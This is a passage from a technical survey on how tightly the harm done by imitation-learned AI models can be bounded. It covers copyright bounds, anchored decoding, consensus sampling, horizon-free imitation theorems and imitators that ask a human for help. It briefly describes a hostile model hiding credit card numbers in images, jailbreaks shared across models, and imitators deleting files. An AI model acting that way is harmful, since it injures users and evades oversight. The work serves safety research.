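Copyright researchers have built systems around multiplicative bounds, which is possible because their reference is a model whose probabilities a program can compute. Vyas and colleagues call a generative model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, its output distribution is within k bits of that of a "safe" model trained without that work. If the distance is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to copy the work. Here the safe model takes the place of the human demonstrator, and copying is the harm. A model trained without a long passage is extremely unlikely to reproduce it, so even a large factor may be tolerable.

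One construction splits the training data in two, so that each work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, divided by 1 − TV so that the total is 1, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models. So k is at most −log₂(1 − TV). Suppose each model recites one memorised text half the time, the two texts are different, and the models otherwise agree. Then the combined model never recites either text, and the bound on k is 1 bit.

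The construction fails when the two models barely overlap. If one is certain to output a work and the other gives it a probability of one in a billion, rescaling makes the combined model certain to output it too. The formula then gives k ≈ 30 bits, which raises the bound on the probability of copying to 1, so the bound rules nothing out. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Aloni Cohen, 2025) proves that a near access-free model can reproduce a training text word for word when the prompt contains only the text's ideas. The bound for a single output is correct, but it protects the user only if k is small and the safe model is unlikely to copy on that prompt.

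Vyas and colleagues applied the construction to language models one token at a time. With models of 350 million parameters, the average limit on k was 0.228 bits per token, about 7% of a token's entropy. They argue, under assumptions they admit are rough, that copying should therefore become less likely as the passage gets longer, because the safe model's chance of writing that exact passage falls faster than the allowance grows.

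This argument works for copying but not for most other harms. The human's probability of deleting a database, for example, needn't fall as the session gets longer. If that probability stays at one in a billion, its surprisal stays at 30 bits, and an allowance that grows by 0.228 bits per token exceeds it after about 130 tokens.

A later system, *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), enforces the limit during generation. It pairs a safe model with a more capable one that may have memorised protected works. At each token, it stays as close to the capable model as it can while keeping KL(served‖safe) within an allowance, and it carries any unused allowance forward. A bound on rare events needs the KL divergence in this direction. By the chain rule, an allowance of k per token limits the total divergence over T tokens to kT.

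Vijayavallabh tested what this total guarantees. The setting that He and colleagues use, 3 nats per token, gives a total of 600 nats over 200 tokens. All 758 protected passages in the test have a surprisal below 600 nats under the safe model, with a median of 205, so the guarantee excludes none of them. At 0.5 nats per token, the guarantee limits the chance of reproducing a typical 50-token stretch to 63%.

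The looseness also appears in practice. In nine pairs of models where the capable one had memorised the passages, copying began when the allowance per token reached between 0.88 and 1.17 times the surprisal per token, which is close to where the guarantee for a whole passage stops providing protection.

Total divergence from the safe model can be capped at a fixed amount for outputs of any length, but this leaves the served model little room to depart from the safe one. Vijayavallabh proves that if the cap is K nats, the expected number of tokens at which the two models diverge by more than ε nats is at most K/ε. With a cap of 10 nats, the divergence can exceed 0.1 nats at no more than 100 tokens on average, whether the output has a thousand tokens or a million.

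One method gets a bound that doesn't depend on output length by drawing n complete drafts from the safe model and serving one of them, picked by any rule. An output can be served only if it is among the n drafts, so its probability is at most n times what the safe model gives it. With 64 drafts, a one-in-a-billion risk becomes at most 64 in a billion. However, the system can never write anything the safe model couldn't have written, and it may multiply the safe model's own faults. When Vijayavallabh deliberately contaminated safe models with protected text, choosing among 64 drafts with a hostile scoring rule increased copying by up to seven times.

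If the "safe" model is an imitator of a human, these methods bound the probability of harm by a multiple of the imitator's own probability of harm. Log-loss training limits that probability only to the human's plus an error term.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces the single trusted reference with a collection of models. It assumes that at least s of them are safe but doesn't require knowing which. The sampler picks a model at random, draws an output from it and finds the probability that each model gives to that output. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. Otherwise it tries again, and after R failed rounds it abstains.

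In any one round, the sampler's chance of returning a given output is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over the s safest models, whichever they are. Over R rounds the union bound gives

Q(B) ≤ R × (average probability of B under the s safest models).

The bound holds for each prompt and for every harmful event, including harms that no inspector could find in the output. In a small test, Kalai and colleagues combined two ordinary image sources with a hostile one that hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time, but the consensus sampler returned none in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The test was easy because the ordinary sources gave the hostile source's pictures very low probabilities, while the hostile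 source gave them probability 1. Consensus gives no protection where the safe models share a weakness, as current models do with some jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training).

R doesn't depend on the length of the output, but the abstention rate does, through the overlap between the safe models. For two models, the overlap is 1 minus their total variation distance. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the sampler abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may shrink exponentially as outputs get longer.

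Suppose the two safe models are 0.01 apart in total variation at each token. Over 1,000 tokens, their overlap could be as low as 0.99^1000, or 0.00004, and the sampler could need about 32,000 rounds to answer half the time. If each safe model causes the harm once in a billion outputs, the bound on the sampler's chance of causing it is only one in 31,000. For a one-token yes-or-no answer, the same two models would overlap by 0.99, and a single round would produce an answer at least 49% of the time.

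## Whether longer outputs must mean weaker guarantees

Most of the bounds so far hold the gap per token fixed as T grows, so they can only weaken with length. But training determines the gap, and a learner with longer recordings sees more of the demonstrator's behaviour, so it might have a smaller gap at each token. Learning theorists have found cases where the error doesn't depend on length and cases where it grows exponentially. The result depends largely on whether the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy.

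### Quadratic cost and linear risk

Suppose an imitator drives a car for T steps along a road that the human demonstrator never leaves. At each step on the road it makes a wrong move with probability ε. A wrong move puts the car in a ditch, where it stays until the episode ends, and every step in the ditch costs 1. A mistake at step t therefore costs T − t + 1. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, so the expected cost is at most

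ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2,

which is never more than T²ε. This is the quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell derived in 2010. In full, the bound from Foster and colleagues mentioned earlier is proportional to R · T · ε, where R is the largest total cost that an episode can have. If every step can cost up to 1, then R equals T and the bound is quadratic.

For a single catastrophe, R is 1 because the harm counts only once per episode. The bound is then Tε, as in the coupling argument. With an error rate of one in 100,000 and 1,000 steps, the car has about a 1% chance of ending up in the ditch and spends about 5 steps there on average. Over 2,000 steps, the chance doubles to about 2%, while the average time in the ditch quadruples to about 20 steps. The quadratic result therefore matters for harms that accumulate, such as errors in a long report where every page builds on an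 early false claim.

### Recoverability and DAgger

Most driving mistakes can be corrected. A human who took the wheel after a bad twitch of the steering would straighten the car within a second or two. Recoverability, μ, is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause, in any state and at any step, if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. It lies between 0 and R.

Suppose the imitator drives the first t steps and the human drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds at most μ to the cost, and only if the imitator's extra action is wrong. Moving it from the start of the episode to the end takes T such changes, so the total expected extra cost is at most μTε′, where ε′ is the imitator's error rate in the states it reaches itself. If a twitch costs three bad steps and ε′ is one in 100,000, the expected cost over 1,000 steps is 0.03, compared with 5 for the car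 in the ditch.

Ordinary recordings don't control ε′, because they contain only states that the human reached. A learner that has never seen a car pointing at the verge may not know how to straighten it. DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, fills this gap by letting the learner drive. The demonstrator labels each state the learner reaches with the action a human would take there, and the learner trains on these labels and drives again. For a deterministic demonstrator and a finite set of candidate policies, the expected cost after n episodes is at most proportional to μT/n. When μ is a small constant, this bound grows linearly in T instead of quadratically.

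This helps much less with irreversible harm. If one command deletes the only copy of a database, a human who takes over afterwards can't restore it. So μ is 1, its largest possible value, and the bound is Tε′, which still grows with length. A harm that takes many steps has the same problem, because μ is a maximum over all states, including one that is a single step from completion. The handover argument itself allows a tighter bound than μ gives. If a human who took over halfway through a dangerous plan would almost always abandon it, the early steps of the plan add very little to the risk.

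Asking the demonstrator also helps when the demonstrator makes slips. Sriraman and colleagues prove that if a learner can question the same noisy expert discussed earlier, and knows how the noise works, the number of episodes it needs to match the expert's noise-free policy grows only as T², not exponentially. In a recording, one slip can throw off every step after it, but when the learner chooses the steps and the expert only comments on each one, a slip spoils only one comment. They tested this on language models that learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from an expert whose steps were corrupted 20% of the time, and on school mathematics problems. In both tasks, learning from comments worked far better than copying when the expert was noisy.

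### A guarantee with no T in it

For a long time the quadratic bound looked like the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that it needn't be. Let Π be a finite set of policies that the learner can represent, and let |Π| be their number. Assume realizability, which means that one of them is exactly the demonstrator's policy. The learner gets n independent recordings of whole trajectories and picks the policy with the lowest log loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

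D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

D is again the Hellinger distance over whole trajectories, and δ is the allowance for an unlucky set of recordings. The length T does not appear in the bound.

The proof considers any policy in Π whose trajectory distribution is at Hellinger distance D from that of the human's policy. The learner can pick it only if it gives the n recordings at least as high a probability as the human's policy does. For one recording, the square root of the ratio of its probability to the human's has average 1 − D²/2, by the definition of Hellinger distance. The recordings are independent, so for all n together the average is (1 − D²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, the chance that the ratio reaches 1 is no larger than this average. The union bound over the policies in Π then limits the chance of picking any policy at distance D or more to |Π| · e^(−nD²/2),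 which equals δ when D² is 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. The argument treats each recording as one draw from a distribution, so the recording's length in tokens makes no difference.

The older analysis goes wrong by using only the average error rate per step. Suppose episodes have 1,000 steps. One policy gets every step wrong in one episode in a thousand, and another gets one step wrong in every episode. Both have an error rate of 0.001 per step, but the first makes errors in 0.1% of episodes and the second in all of them. An analysis based only on this rate has to assume the worse case, the second policy. But if the demonstrator is deterministic, the second policy disagrees with every recording, so a learner that compares whole recordings will never choose it.

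The theorem is consistent with the growth derived earlier. At a fixed gap per token, the distance between whole outputs still grows with T. The theorem shows that training on longer recordings reduces the gap per token roughly in proportion to 1/T, which cancels this growth.

For a harm that the human never commits, the imitator's probability of it is at most D², as shown earlier. With a million candidate policies, a million recordings and δ = 0.01, that is at most 0.0037% per episode at any length. (Running the imitator for many episodes is another matter.)

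The guarantee covers outputs of the same length T as the recordings, and it does not depend on T only when the number of recordings is fixed. A developer usually has a fixed number of tokens instead. N tokens make N/T recordings of length T, so the bound becomes 2T log(|Π|/δ)/N, which grows in proportion to T. Ten thousand recordings of a hundred tokens contain as much text as a hundred recordings of ten thousand tokens, but the bound for the longer recordings is a hundred times weaker.

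The size of Π also matters. If the learner uses separate parameters for each step, log |Π| is a sum of T terms and grows with T. The transformers behind today's language models apply the same parameters at every position, so their log |Π| can stay fixed. In the realizable setting with shared parameters, Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the demonstrator, as DAgger does, can't improve the worst-case growth with length, though it can help in other ways. In one of their examples, the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, and the second action can make up for any choice of the first. A learner with only recordings has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the easy correction.

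Human demonstrators act partly at random, which weakens the guarantee on total cost. The bound then contains a term proportional to σD, where σ² measures how much the demonstrator's own results vary by chance, and this term shrinks only as 1/√n. If costs of up to 1 accumulate at every step, the learner may again need a number of recordings that grows as T². Rare harms largely avoid this problem because their variance is small. Foster and colleagues show that σ² is at most the variance of the demonstrator's total cost, which is less than p for a harm with probability p. When p is close to zero, the σD term almost vanishes, leaving a bound of about D², up to a logarithmic factor. This agrees with the Hellinger bound for rare harms, (√p + D)².

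### What happened in the experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training one neural network to copy another with the same architecture, so the copy could in principle be exact. They varied episode length, kept the number of recordings fixed, and scaled rewards so that a perfect episode had the same total reward at every length.

In Walker2d, a simulation in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, episodes ran from 50 to 500 steps, and the copy's shortfall in reward was about the same at all lengths. In the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall shrank slightly as episodes got longer, perhaps because longer recordings contain more examples. In a simple driving game with obstacles, it grew a little.

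The fourth task was the closest to language. A small transformer had to complete a string of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, and it scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Here the shortfall clearly increased with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, since closing a longer string correctly takes a more complicated policy and so a larger Π. As evidence, they show that the product of the norms of the expert network's weights also grew with length, and grew much less in the driving game. This is plausible, though the product of norms is only a rough proxy for complexity. If it is right, it probably applies to ordinary writing as well, since a long legal contract has to be consistent with itself in ways that a text message doesn't.

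### When no available policy is the human's

All four experiments gave the copy the same architecture as the original, which guaranteed realizability or came close to it. A person's policy isn't the output of a transformer, so Π may contain only approximations of it, which is called misspecification.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that minimizing log loss can then select a poor approximation of the human even when Π contains a good one. Let D_best be the Hellinger distance over whole outputs between the human and the best policy in Π. Even with unlimited data, next-token training can return a policy whose squared distance from the human is of order T · D_best², up to a constant ceiling. Their example uses only two candidate policies. The version below keeps that structure and adds numbers and a harm for illustration.

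In this example, outputs have 1,000 tokens, and one prompt in a million asks for a fixed text, which the human recites perfectly. Model A gives each correct token of that text a probability of only ½ and otherwise behaves exactly like the human. Model B recites the text perfectly but fails on another kind of prompt, which makes up 693 in a million. On those prompts, one in five of its outputs starts with a command to delete the user's files, which the human never writes.

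| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that go wrong, per million | 1 | 139 |
| Kind of error | garbled text | deleted files |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.000002 | 0.000146 |
| Excess log loss per output, nats | 0.000693 | 0.000155 |

Model B goes wrong 139 times as often as model A and does more damage, yet training selects it because its log loss is lower. The garbled recitation spoils only one output, but it adds log 2 nats to model A's loss at each of 1,000 tokens. The deletion adds log(5/4) nats to model B's loss, and only once. With the same prompts, model A would have the lower loss and be selected if outputs were 223 tokens or shorter, but not if they were longer.

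In principle, a learner's guarantee need not weaken as outputs get longer. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the ρ-estimator, which compares each candidate policy with every rival on whole recordings and limits the influence of any one recording. A garbled recitation then counts about as much as any other failed output. The method's squared error is at most a constant times D_best² plus a term that shrinks with more data, and neither term depends on T for a fixed policy class. But the method requires searching over pairs of policies to find the one that loses by the least to its strongest rival, which is impractical for large models.

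Methods that need less computation have limits. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when each step has its own parameters, any method that minimises a sum of losses over tokens can end up with a squared error of order T · D_best². In their proof D_best² is 2^−T, which is so small that the result may not matter in practice. They also study a simple class of models that choose each token by a softmax over fixed features. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm for this class can reduce the factor T to one that grows more slowly than every power of T. This does not rule out an intermediate factor such as √T. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they give an efficient algorithm that learns the text in blocks instead of single tokens, which reduces the factor by any chosen constant.

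### Two theorems that seem to disagree

In May 2026 Xu and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They measure error by KL divergence, with the human as the first argument, and prove that next-token training has error at most 1 + c times that of the best policy in Π, for any c > 0, plus an estimation term. The factor 1 + c doesn't depend on T, but the estimation term is proportional to T/n, and they prove that this growth with T is unavoidable even when all steps share their parameters. They consider it better for T to appear in the estimation term, because more data reduces estimation error but can't fix a poor set of policies. In their view, the factor T in the Hellinger result is an artefact of the choice of distance.

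Both theorems are correct. As the table shows, the two distances rank the models differently. Model B has the lower KL divergence, which is what log loss measures, so choosing it was not a training error by that standard.

In fact, much of the Hellinger result follows from the KL result. Suppose that no model in Π ever gives a token less than 1/W of the human's probability for it. Over T tokens the human's probability for a text is then at most W^T times the model's. A standard inequality, which Rohatgi and colleagues use in one of their proofs, limits the KL divergence in this situation to (2 + T log W) times the squared Hellinger distance. Now let the data be unlimited, so that training finds the policy with the lowest KL divergence. Squared Hellinger distance never exceeds KL divergence, so

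D² ≤ lowest KL in Π ≤ KL of the Hellinger-best policy ≤ (2 + T log W) · D_best².

The factor T enters at the last step, where a text that the model gets badly wrong counts once in Hellinger distance but up to T times in KL divergence.

Training keeps the KL divergence within a constant factor of the best available policy's, but the best policy's divergence typically grows with length, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also use Pinsker's inequality to convert KL into a limit on harm, which brings back the square-root growth. So under misspecification neither theorem gives a guarantee that holds at every length. For safety, the Hellinger ranking seems more useful than the ranking that training follows, because it corresponds more closely to the number of outputs that go wrong.

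### Does misspecification cause the growth in practice?

Some evidence comes from *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025), in which policies learned to control a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid by imitating an expert. The expert had the exact state of the body, while the imitator had only the last three camera images. The problem was deliberately misspecified, because no policy based on three images can reproduce the expert exactly. As episodes lengthened from 50 to 450 steps, with rewards scaled for length, the shortfall of behaviour cloning grew strongly. DAgger's grew less, probably because the imitator could learn to recover from its mistakes.

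Foster and colleagues had found almost no such growth in Walker2d, where the imitator could copy the demonstrator exactly. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification, more than a shortage of recordings, may be the fundamental source of length dependence in behaviour cloning. The pattern matches what the theory predicts, but the two papers used different bodies, inputs and training losses. A cleaner test would run the same task twice, hiding the state from the imitator in only one run.

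Their theoretical model also separates two kinds of missing information. Suppose each observation misleads the imitator about the hidden state with a small probability δ. If the world is deterministic, the imitator can combine its observations and soon work out the state, so its total distance from the expert stays of order δ regardless of the episode length T. If the state is redrawn at random at every step, earlier observations don't help, and the distance can grow as δT until it reaches its maximum.

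### Exponential growth in continuous control

In robotics, an imitator's error can grow faster than linearly or quadratically with the length of the run. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) restates lower bounds that Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2025 for systems with continuous states and actions. In some of these systems, the imitator's error over a run of T steps is at least C^T times its error on the expert's own recordings, for some C above 1. At C = 1.1, the factor is about 14,000 after 100 steps and 190 million after 200. The error is capped at 1 per step, so this exponential growth eventually stops.

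This happens even when the expert is robust and any disturbance to the expert's path dies away. A robot arm never reproduces an angle exactly, so it leaves the expert's path slightly at the first step. The recordings cover only that path, so the learned policy may push the arm further away once it is off the path, and the next step then starts from a larger error. If the system is unstable without feedback, no learning algorithm that has only the expert's recordings can avoid this. If the system is stable, the result covers only learners that return smooth policies that react only to the current state.

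The theorem of Foster and colleagues gives no useful guarantee here. If an imitator's actions differ even slightly from those of a deterministic expert, their trajectories never coincide, so the Hellinger distance between them is at its maximum from the first step. For a robot arm, what matters is how far it is from the expert's trajectory, which Hellinger distance doesn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues prove that either of two common practices in robotics can prevent the exponential growth. In stable systems, the policy can use action chunking, which means committing to a short sequence of actions and executing it without reacting to new observations. In less stable systems, the expert can demonstrate while noise disturbs the controls, so that the recordings include recoveries. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require querying the expert again after the recordings are made. Action chunking seems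 to work for other reasons too. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks and found that acting one step at a time on an observation from several steps earlier did just as well as chunking.

### Which case is a language model?

A language model that imitates people chooses from a finite vocabulary, so it can write exactly the token that the human would have written, and usually it makes no error that needs correcting. The exponential lower bounds rely on small errors that are always present, so they don't carry over to text.

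The horizon-free theorem fits language models in some respects, since they train on log loss and share parameters across positions. But realizability almost certainly fails, as Rohatgi and colleagues also suggest for models of limited capacity that learn from the whole internet. The scaling law fitted for Chinchilla gives a rough estimate of how large the failure is. Its parameter-count term is the loss that would remain if a model of that size had unlimited data. With the rounded constants, this term is about 0.08 nats per token, roughly a third of the estimated gap. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 84 nats, which more recordings would not remove.

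Even with realizability, simply counting policies would make the theorem vacuous for a model of this size. Seventy billion parameters of 16 bits each give a log |Π| of about 780 billion nats. Chinchilla's training text, cut into documents of 1,000 tokens, makes 1.4 billion recordings. The upper bound on D² is then about 1,100, but D² can never exceed 2. Networks generalise far better than such counts imply, so this shows only that the theorem in its simplest form can't certify a real model.

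The closest match is therefore the misspecified case with discrete actions, where the KL divergence grows in proportion to length and so weakens the guarantee. Whether real models' errors accumulate at a steady rate per token has to be measured.

Hidden information complicates the comparison with Song and colleagues' robots. A doctor who writes "take two tablets" has seen the patient's chart. A model that hasn't seen it could recommend two tablets exactly as often as doctors do, and so match the distribution of their texts perfectly, while giving the advice to the wrong patients. Facts that stay fixed through a conversation resemble the deterministic world, since the model can gather them as it goes. The situation of an agent working in a changing environment that only the human could see would be closer to the world that is redrawn at random at every step.

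A language model's misspecification may also lie mostly in style and knowledge, with little in the behaviour that matters for safety. A softmax can't give a forbidden token a probability of exactly zero, but it can come very close. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and scores between −10 and 10, the lowest possible probability is about 2 in 100 trillion, which adds up to only 2 in 100 billion over 1,000 tokens. So a network can represent a policy that almost never produces the forbidden token at any practical length. But we can't tell from the recordings whether training has found such a policy. A policy that takes the forbidden action in one episode in n, and otherwise acts as the human does, fits n harmless recordings almost as well as one that never takes it. Their total log loss differs by about 1 nat, whether the episodes are short or long.

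## Imitators that keep learning and ask for help

The imitators discussed so far stop learning before anyone uses them, so nothing corrects a flaw that the recordings didn't reveal. A learner that keeps watching the human can treat each wrong prediction as evidence, and an old result limits its total error however long it runs.

### A lifetime limit on error

Suppose a predictor has a list of candidate models of the human, and one of them is exactly right. The list may be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered. Each model starts with a prior weight, and the weights add up to 1. The predictor forecasts the human's next action by taking a weighted average of the models' forecasts. When it observes the human's action, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescaling the weights so they again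 add up to 1.

Let w be the prior weight of the true model. The predictor's probability for a whole sequence of actions is the weighted sum of the models' probabilities for it, so it is at least w times the human's. The logarithm of the ratio between the human's probability and the predictor's is therefore at most log(1/w), however long the sequence is. By the chain rule, the average of this log ratio is the sum of the KL divergences at every step, with the human first. So

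Σₜ E[KL(human‖predictor) at step t] ≤ log(1/w).

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that predictors of this kind converge to the truth. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* (2001) extends his result to any countable list of models, any prior weights and any finite set of symbols.

With a million equally weighted models, the total gap is at most 13.8 nats over the whole future. A constant gap of 0.08 nats per token, the 2026 estimate for the best language model, would exceed that total after about 173 tokens. The earlier bounds grew with length because the gap stayed the same at every token, but here a gap can't persist because a model that keeps predicting badly keeps losing weight.

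The limit can't be lowered in general, as *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (2003) shows for closely related error bounds. For example, suppose a predictor starts with equal weight on 2²⁰ models, one for each possible way to answer 20 yes-or-no questions. Before the human answers each question, half the remaining weight is on each answer, so the predictor loses log 2 nats per question. After 20 questions it has lost 20 log 2 nats (about 13.9), which is exactly log(1/w).

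The size of the limit depends on how complicated the human is. In Solomonoff's version, the list contains every computable model, and a model's weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for it. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (1999) gives the limit as log 2 times the length of the shortest program for the correct model, plus a constant. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has guessed that a correct model of a person would have a prior weight below 2 to the power of minus 100 trillion. The limit would then be at least 69 trillion nats, or 69 nats for each of the trillion tokens in the running example. A predictor that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would lose at most 11.5 nats per token. So for a model class that large, the lifetime limit is finite but too loose to rule anything out over the whole deployment.

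### When the errors come and how bad they are

A limit on the total error doesn't restrict when the errors occur. Suppose a false model agrees with the human for a million steps, losing no weight, and then predicts that the human will wipe a customer's database. If it and the true model are the only ones left and started with equal weights, the predictor then gives the deletion a probability of one half. The resulting error is 0.69 nats, well within the limit.

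*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) bounds how many times the error can be large. For the million equally weighted models, its formula gives at most a 5% chance that the squared Hellinger distance exceeds 0.01 at more than about 27,600 steps. The bound does not limit how late those steps can occur.

The total also doesn't limit how much harm an error does. For a harm that the human never commits, the earlier bound of 1 − e^−KL becomes 1 − w, which is 99.9999% with a million equally weighted models. An imitator that acts on the predictor's average can reach this figure, because every false model might commit the harm at the first step.

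The theorem assumes that the predictor sees the human's choice at every step, but once the predictor acts in the human's place, nobody finds out what the human would have done. The predictor therefore needs a way to recognise when to let the human choose. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) took a step towards this. It proved limits on the total KL error that hold with high probability, where earlier work had mostly bounded the average, and studied how a predictor can put an upper limit on its own current error. It applied these results to the "Knows What It Knows" framework, in which a learner must either predict accurately or signal that it can't.

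### Acting only where the models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, used the same principle to build an imitator for a world that never restarts, whereas earlier theory assumed repeated episodes. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients of a software company. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients will need.

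At each step the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight and makes a shortlist. A model stays on the shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, it asks the human to choose. It updates the weights only after the human has chosen.

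Suppose there are two possible actions and two models on the shortlist. One gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks the human with probability 0.1.

If the true model is on the shortlist, the imitator never chooses an action more often than the human would. The human may also choose that action when asked, so its total probability at each step is at most (1 + θ) times the human's. This is the limit on probability ratios from the earlier section on rare harms. Nobody could check that limit directly, but here the imitator enforces it without knowing the human's probabilities. An action that the human never takes has probability zero under the true model, so the imitator never takes it either.

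Cohen and colleagues tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the agent answers yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² (531,441) possible models. A client leaves when the recommendations make some other set of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the client's own.

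With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the agent for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client left in any run. Clients make requests at only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of requests.

After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading model gave one set of answers for the second client a probability of 0.222. Other models on the shortlist gave it probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, and the imitator cautiously used the lowest, 0.111. For the third client, who makes fewer requests, the imitator was still unsure about one preference, with 80% of the posterior weight on 1/3 and 20% on 2/3.

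This test is favourable because the true model was on the list, the list was short, and each answer ruled out a good share of the alternatives.

### The five theorems

Let |A| be the number of possible actions. The bounds depend on the constant

s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks for help. The expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited future is at most s. The imitator may still ask infinitely many questions, but they must become rarer. Two of the three factors of θ come from the squared disagreement between the models on the shortlist, which has a finite expected total over the steps where the human acts, much as in ordinary Bayesian prediction. The third factor is the probability θ that the human acts.

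The true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w (Theorem 2). Cohen and colleagues prove this by tracking the reciprocal of the true model's weight, which starts at 1/w and never rises on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α/w. The remaining theorems apply only while the true model stays on the shortlist.

By Theorem 3, the imitator's own action probabilities approach the human's. If the total difference between the two over all actions is cubed at each step, the expected sum of these cubes is at most s/(1 − α/w).

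Theorem 4 bounds KL(imitator‖human), the direction that constrains rare harms, over the first t steps. Each step adds at most θ to the divergence. If the cubes of the θs sum to s, the θs themselves sum to at most s^(1/3) · t^(2/3), which they reach when they are all equal. The bound on the divergence therefore grows as t^(2/3), which is slower than the linear growth at a constant gap but has no ceiling. For a run a thousand times longer, the bound is a hundred times larger in total and a tenth as large per step.

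Theorem 5 turns this into a bound on harm. Let p be the probability that the human causes a given harm within t steps, and let q be the probability that the imitator causes it while the true model is on the shortlist. The imitator gives each run at most a product of factors (1 + θ) times the human's probability. Since the average of Σθ³ over all runs is at most s, its average over the harmful runs, which make up a fraction q of the total, is at most s/q. Harmful runs could thus be exactly the ones in which the imitator was unusually uncertain. Combining these facts gives

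p ≥ q · exp[−(t²s/q)^(1/3)].

Theorem 5 solves this for q. When p is extremely small, this gives roughly q ≤ t²s / [log(1/p)]³, so q must go to zero as p does, though far more slowly. Like the earlier bounds, Theorems 4 and 5 assume the world responds the same way no matter who acts.

The imitator's total probability of causing the harm is at most q + α/w. This bound also has an additive error, α/w, because the true model may drop off the shortlist. Making the error small requires a small α, which raises s sharply. If w is 0.5 and there are two actions, bringing α/w down to one in a billion requires an s of about 10³⁰.

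### Theorem 5 with numbers

The bounds are weak even in a very easy case. Suppose there are only two actions, the true model starts with half the weight, α is 0.05 and the run lasts 100 steps. Then s = 2 × 8,000 × 60 = 960,000. The table compares the theorems' limits with what holds for any 100-step run in which the true model stays on the shortlist.

| Quantity | Limit from the theorem | Limit without it |
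|---|---|---|
| Sum of θ³ (Theorem 1) | 960,000 | 100 |
| Sum of cubed differences from the human (Theorem 3) | 1,070,000 | 100 |
| KL(imitator‖human), nats (Theorem 4) | 2,624 | about 69 |
| Harm probability p at which the bound starts to exclude anything (Theorem 5) | 10⁻⁹²³ | 10⁻³⁰ |

For Theorem 5, the product t²s is 9.6 billion, and its cube root is about 2,125. Setting q to 1 in the inequality above shows that the theorem can rule out that harm is certain only if p is below e^−2125, or about 10⁻⁹²³. For the theorem to guarantee that q is at most one in a thousand, p would have to be below about 10⁻⁹²³³.

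Human behaviour rarely involves probabilities this small. If the human gave every action a probability of at least one in a billion at each of the 100 steps, every sequence of actions would have a probability of at least 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. Leaving aside improbable events in the environment, Theorem 5 would then give no useful bound on the probability of any harm the human could commit.

The last column for Theorem 5 comes from a much simpler argument. Since θ is at most 1, no step can more than double an action's probability, so over 100 steps the factor is at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. With these values of s and α, Theorem 5 becomes tighter than this simple limit only after about 2.9 million steps. By then both bounds are vacuous unless the human's probability of causing the harm is below about 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁰⁰⁰.

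Theorem 1's bound is very loose in the travel agency example. If all 531,441 models started with equal weight, it would limit the expected sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The true value can't have been much above 487, because θ³ is never more than θ, and the sum of the θs is the expected number of questions. Theorem 2 gives a much more useful bound for the same example, limiting the chance that the true model ever leaves the shortlist to about 5 in a billion.

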